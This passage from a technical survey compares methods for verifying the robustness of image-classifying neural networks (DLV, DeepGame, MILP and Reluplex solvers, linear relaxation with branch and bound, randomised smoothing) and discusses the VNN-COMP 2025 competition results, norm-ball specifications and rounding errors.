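Liu and colleagues classify verifiers by whether they compute the set of reachable outputs, solve an optimisation problem, or search for a counterexample. They describe DLV as combining search and reachability, and as the only method they had seen that searches the hidden layers. DLV also accepts any activation function, while many other verifiers handle only ReLU.

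Liu and colleagues wrote simplified versions of the methods to compare them. Their version of DLV samples each hidden unit separately, so a layer with k units needs only 2k branches. It also replaces the original's layer-by-layer backward pass with a single optimisation problem covering every layer back to the input, which avoids losing a real adversarial example between layers.

The simplified version also changes how DLV reaches a "safe" verdict. Its search can find a counterexample but cannot certify safety, because a search tree built by rules of thumb may miss class changes. The program therefore reports that a property holds only if interval arithmetic proves it, by tracking the lowest and highest value each unit can take.

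Liu and colleagues ran this version of DLV on a network with two hidden layers of two units each. It reported that the property held, as did the other 15 methods. That result came from interval arithmetic, so it is not evidence for or against DLV's own search. This version accepts only networks with one output, so they could not include it in their MNIST tests.

Huang, DLV's first author, was among those who helped Liu and colleagues clarify the algorithms and review drafts, so they are unlikely to have misread DLV. Their 77 references include neither SafeCV nor DeepGame. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* covers the Oxford work more fully, but some of the methods' developers co-wrote it, so it is not an outside assessment.

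The group's later review, *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), classifies game-based search as an incomplete method, which may fail to reach a verdict. It calls computing the maximum safe radius (MSR) intractable and describes DeepGame as an approximation with bounded error, given a Lipschitz condition and an over-estimate of the Lipschitz constant. It does not discuss the gap in the error-bound theorem, whose condition almost never holds when the ball contains an adversarial example.

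Kwiatkowska and Zhang are also more reserved about the traffic-light result, in which changing a single pixel turns "red" into "green". They call the example arguably artificial, though potentially unsafe in a car with no fallback. Because certification takes so much computation, they recommend it for safety- or security-critical uses and suggest less computationally demanding diagnostic methods for other uses.

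### Exact solvers

An exact verifier translates the whole network into constraints and asks a solver whether any picture in the region gets the wrong class. The difficult part is ReLU, which behaves differently for negative and positive inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the standard encoding for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a unit's input ẑ lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output z satisfies

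z ≥ 0, z ≤ uδ, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1

Setting δ to 0 forces z to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces z to equal ẑ. This is exact, so a "safe" verdict applies to every point in the region without relying on a grid or a Lipschitz constant.

Reluplex reaches the same answer by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. Units can temporarily break the ReLU rule while Reluplex repairs them one at a time. If a unit needs too many repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one for each behaviour of that unit.

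A yes-or-no verifier can find a radius by binary search, as Carlini, Katz and colleagues did with Reluplex in 2017. For the toy picture under L∞, the search would start with the interval from 0 to 0.4, because an adversarial example is known at 0.4.

| Distance tested | Verdict | MSR lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Adversarial example exists | 0 and 0.2 |
| 0.1 | Safe | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 0.15 | Adversarial example exists (a tie) | 0.1 and 0.15 |
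| 0.125 | Safe | 0.125 and 0.15 |

Each query halves the remaining interval, so 20 queries shrink it by a factor of about a million. MIPVerify, a mixed-integer linear programming tool by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, avoids this search by directly minimising the distance to a misclassified image. That minimum distance is, by definition, the maximum safe radius.

The computation time goes into the individual queries. If the behaviour of U units is undecided, a solver may have to consider 2ᵁ cases. DeepGame's computation time also grows exponentially, but with the number of input dimensions. This favours exact solvers when the region is small, because most units then behave the same way throughout it and need no splitting, while all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can still change.

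*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) reports that purely exact methods do not scale to large, deep networks, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives their worst-case complexity as exponential in network size. In Liu and colleagues' tests, three solvers, including Reluplex, failed to finish any of 150 MNIST problems within 2,500 seconds each. The solvers tested were teaching versions written for readability, so the original tools may do better.

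### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

A relaxation replaces each undecided ReLU with a simpler set that contains all its possible outputs. Fast-Lin and CROWN bound the output between two straight lines. For an input ẑ between l and u, the output is at or below u(ẑ − l)/(u − l) and at or above αẑ for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier passes these bounds from layer to layer until it has linear bounds on the class scores.

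A small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang's review shows how much precision this loses. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and three of its units compute

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂)

Interval arithmetic allows z₁ and z₂ to reach 2 at the same time, which gives an upper bound of 8 for z₃. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's linear bounds give 7, because they include how both units depend on the same inputs. The true maximum is 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

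Branch and bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. In this network, one split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ is enough, because z₁ then follows an exact rule on each side, which gives a limit of 6 on both. A verifier keeps splitting until every part is proved safe or one yields a counterexample. Given enough time, this settles the question for ReLU networks, and a good relaxation settles many parts early.

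Without any splitting, a relaxation can still give a lower bound on the MSR. Fast-Lin tests a radius, then tries a larger one if the proof succeeds or a smaller one if it fails. A failed proof doesn't show that an adversarial example exists, so the largest radius it proves safe may be smaller than the MSR.

The final step is quick for the usual norms, because moving the input by a distance ε changes a linear function with weights v by at most ε‖v‖_q, where q is 1 for L∞, 2 for L2 and ∞ for L1. In the toy network, the weights on the four pixels are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the score difference starts at 0.6, so it stays positive at every distance below 0.15 under L∞, 0.3 under L2 and 0.6 under L1. These are the exact MSRs. The margin formula that DeepGame uses, g/H, gave slightly smaller values.

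Like DeepGame's heuristic, Fast-Lip divides the margin by a limit on the rate of change, but it computes that limit from the network's weights and only for the region around the picture. DeepGame's users must supply this sound constant themselves. Liu and colleagues left out CLEVER, an earlier tool that estimates the same kind of bound, because its estimates are unsound.

Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 20 units, allowing each pixel to change by about one grey level. Interval arithmetic took 97 microseconds and gave the loosest bounds. ConvDual, which propagates bounds in the same way as Fast-Lin, took 1.1 milliseconds. The method with the tightest bounds, which solves a linear program for each unit, took 30 seconds. Most of the bounds became looser in deeper layers.

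### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs. The program adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. This vote defines a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every L2 distance below

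σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 0.25 for the toy picture and pixel values are unbounded. The noise on the difference between the rows has a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference starts at 0.6, which is 1.2 standard deviations above zero, so p is about 88.5%. The radius is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which equals the exact MSR.

In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. If 885 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as A, p is at least about 85% with 99.9% confidence, which supports a radius of 0.26. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, though more samples can reduce it. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Their boundaries are the same in the toy example but differ in general.

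Smoothing treats the network more fully as a black box than DeepGame does, because it doesn't need the network's Lipschitz constant. But users have to deploy the smoothed classifier instead of the original, and the guarantee they get is statistical.

### Guarantees, access and scale

| Method | Guarantee | Access needed | Distance | Scale in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLV | No class change at the tested points; the whole region only if the steps are minimal | Weights | Box around chosen values in a layer | VGG16 (138 million parameters), searching under 1% of one layer |
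| DeepGame | Upper and lower bounds on the MSR; the lower bound needs a sound Lipschitz constant | Outputs for the search; weights for the constant | L1, L2 or L∞ | About 1.15 million parameters |
| Exact solvers | Exact verdict or exact MSR | Weights | Usually L1 or L∞ | Aircraft-control network with 300 hidden units |
| Linear relaxation | Lower bound on the MSR | Weights | L1, L2 or L∞ | MNIST networks with up to ten hidden layers |
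| Relaxation with branch and bound | Exact verdict for ReLU networks, given enough time | Weights | Usually L∞ | Competition problems on image networks with millions of parameters |
| Randomised smoothing | Lower bound for the smoothed classifier, with a stated chance of error | Outputs | L2 | Limited mainly by the cost of running the network many times |

No published test seems to run DeepGame and a solver-based or relaxation-based verifier on the same network and compare the radii they prove. The closest comparison is DeepGO's test against SHERLOCK and Reluplex, on networks with two inputs.

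Results in different norms can be roughly compared because the L2 distance between two pictures is never smaller than the L∞ distance. A proof at an L∞ radius of 0.02, the smaller radius in Liu and colleagues' MNIST problems, would cover DeepGame's whole L2 ball of radius 0.012 around the same picture. It would also cover changing every pixel by 0.02, an L2 distance of 0.56. Other verifiers were therefore being tested on much larger regions than DeepGame had certified, but this doesn't show that they would have succeeded on DeepGame's network.

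### The 2025 competition

Researchers have compared neural network verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, listed here in order of score. The counts come from the 16 benchmarks in the main track, many of which do not involve images.

| Tool | Main method | Proved safe | Counterexamples found |
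|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical case-splitting with bounds on the network | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | Geometric sets that enclose each layer's outputs, with branch and bound | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | Geometric sets, with splitting | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | Geometric sets, after a search for counterexamples | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | Geometric sets at several levels of precision | 810 | 786 |
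| SobolBox | Sampling and local optimisation | 1,122 | 317 |

Each tool entered between 9 and 16 of the benchmarks, which affects its total. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound combined with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

None of the seven descriptions mentions a two-player game or a layer-by-layer search like DLV's, so these methods appear to play no part in the competition's leading tools. They may still be used elsewhere, since the competition does not cover all verification research. Some tools still search for adversarial examples as a first stage. NNV, for instance, tests a fixed number of samples and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property.

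The main track's image classifiers included residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers. These networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and classified pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. The organisers of these benchmarks removed pictures that the basic version of CROWN could already verify and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest.

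VGG16, the largest network by number of parameters, appeared in the secondary track. Several teams entered that track, but the published totals cover only the main track, so they exclude the number of VGG16 problems solved.

Parameter counts can be misleading here, as they were for DLV. One benchmark used networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Another used vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its proposers made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 60%, and the pixels could change by one grey level.

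One benchmark used German traffic signs, as had some of the Oxford experiments. Its networks restrict most or all of their weights to +1 or −1, which makes them small and quick to run. For each of three networks, the proposers picked three images and five L∞ radii from 1 to 15, giving 45 problems with a limit of eight minutes each.

### Gaps between test points

The Oxford group uses a Lipschitz constant to answer the objection that a grid can miss an adversarial example, but it published its lower bounds without such a constant.

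Solvers and relaxations avoid this problem because they treat each pixel as a continuous range. However, they may report a counterexample that lies between grey levels and so matches no stored image, or spend time ruling out such points.

### Norm balls and human similarity

Every method in the comparison table checks a region that someone has chosen in advance. This is usually a norm ball, which contains images that nobody would meet in practice and leaves out ordinary changes such as a slight turn of the camera. Better algorithms cannot fix this, because the problem is the property being verified. Kwiatkowska and Zhang acknowledge that recognising traffic signs is hard to specify as well as to solve.

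Defenders of norm balls usually argue that they are precise and easy to compute with, and that a network that fails inside a tiny one is clearly fragile. Some competition benchmarks try to improve on norm balls by building the region from realistic changes. MetaRoom does this by moving or turning a camera in a detailed model of a room. Another benchmark connects the classifier under test to a network that generates sheared versions of a handwritten digit, so the verifier varies the amount of shear instead of the pixels.

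These regions are closer to what a user cares about, but the proofs depend on the model that generates the images. The regions can also be very small. The MetaRoom paper gives a camera movement of 0.00001 metres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees as examples. The Oxford video method involves a similar trade-off because it measures changes in motion.

### One certificate for one picture

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers want to understand robustness in all relevant balls, not just one. Because "relevant" has no formal definition, they usually use the balls around test set inputs instead. The paper proposes verifying these balls in groups to save work.

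Researchers often report the share of test images that a verifier can certify at a fixed radius. Unlike the average radius that Ruan and colleagues used, this share shows how many images meet a minimum standard. Computing it at many radii reveals the whole distribution of maximum safe radii (MSRs). An image's MSR determines whether the image is safe at any given radius, which is a good reason to find it despite the computation required.

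Global robustness in a stricter sense limits how much a network's outputs may differ between any two inputs that are close together. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) develops a method for such properties and notes that most existing verifiers consider only local (pointwise) robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) likewise calls local robustness the most widely studied property. Local robustness, which Huang and colleagues chose in 2016, is therefore still the field's default.

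Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe proving what proportion of a region's volume is classified correctly. The toy network, for example, is not robust in the L∞ ball of radius 0.2, but B takes up only 0.26% of the ball's volume. Knowing the correct proportion is useful if changes occur at random, but it offers little protection against an attacker who looks for the 0.26%.

### Rounding errors

Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A rounding error can change the class of an image near a decision boundary, and different hardware can round differently. Such differences appeared in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years.

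They therefore scored the tools twice. The strict count included only counterexamples that worked on the evaluation machine, and the tolerant count also included those that missed by up to 0.000001. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one.

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict | Wrong or unsupported answers, tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
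| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

For each tool, the number of accepted "safe" verdicts fell by as much as the number of errors rose. The extra errors were therefore "safe" verdicts that a borderline counterexample contradicted. Many of these verdicts may be correct in exact arithmetic, so the tolerant figures do not measure how often the tools' reasoning fails.

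Like SafeCV, SobolBox treats the network as a black box and searches for violations. It reports "safe" when the search finds none, and its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Even under the strict count, 55 of its 1,177 "safe" verdicts, or about 5%, were wrong.

Developers have responded to the rounding problem in several ways. PyRAT's team designed its calculations to allow for rounding. Two of the 2025 benchmarks contain problems with known answers, so a false proof reveals a bug. Kaulen and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

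The Oxford tools run the actual network at each test point, so their results there account for rounding on that machine. This protects them only partly, because between test points they rely on a Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic. A sound certificate for the deployed program would have to subtract a bound on the rounding error from each margin before dividing by the constant.
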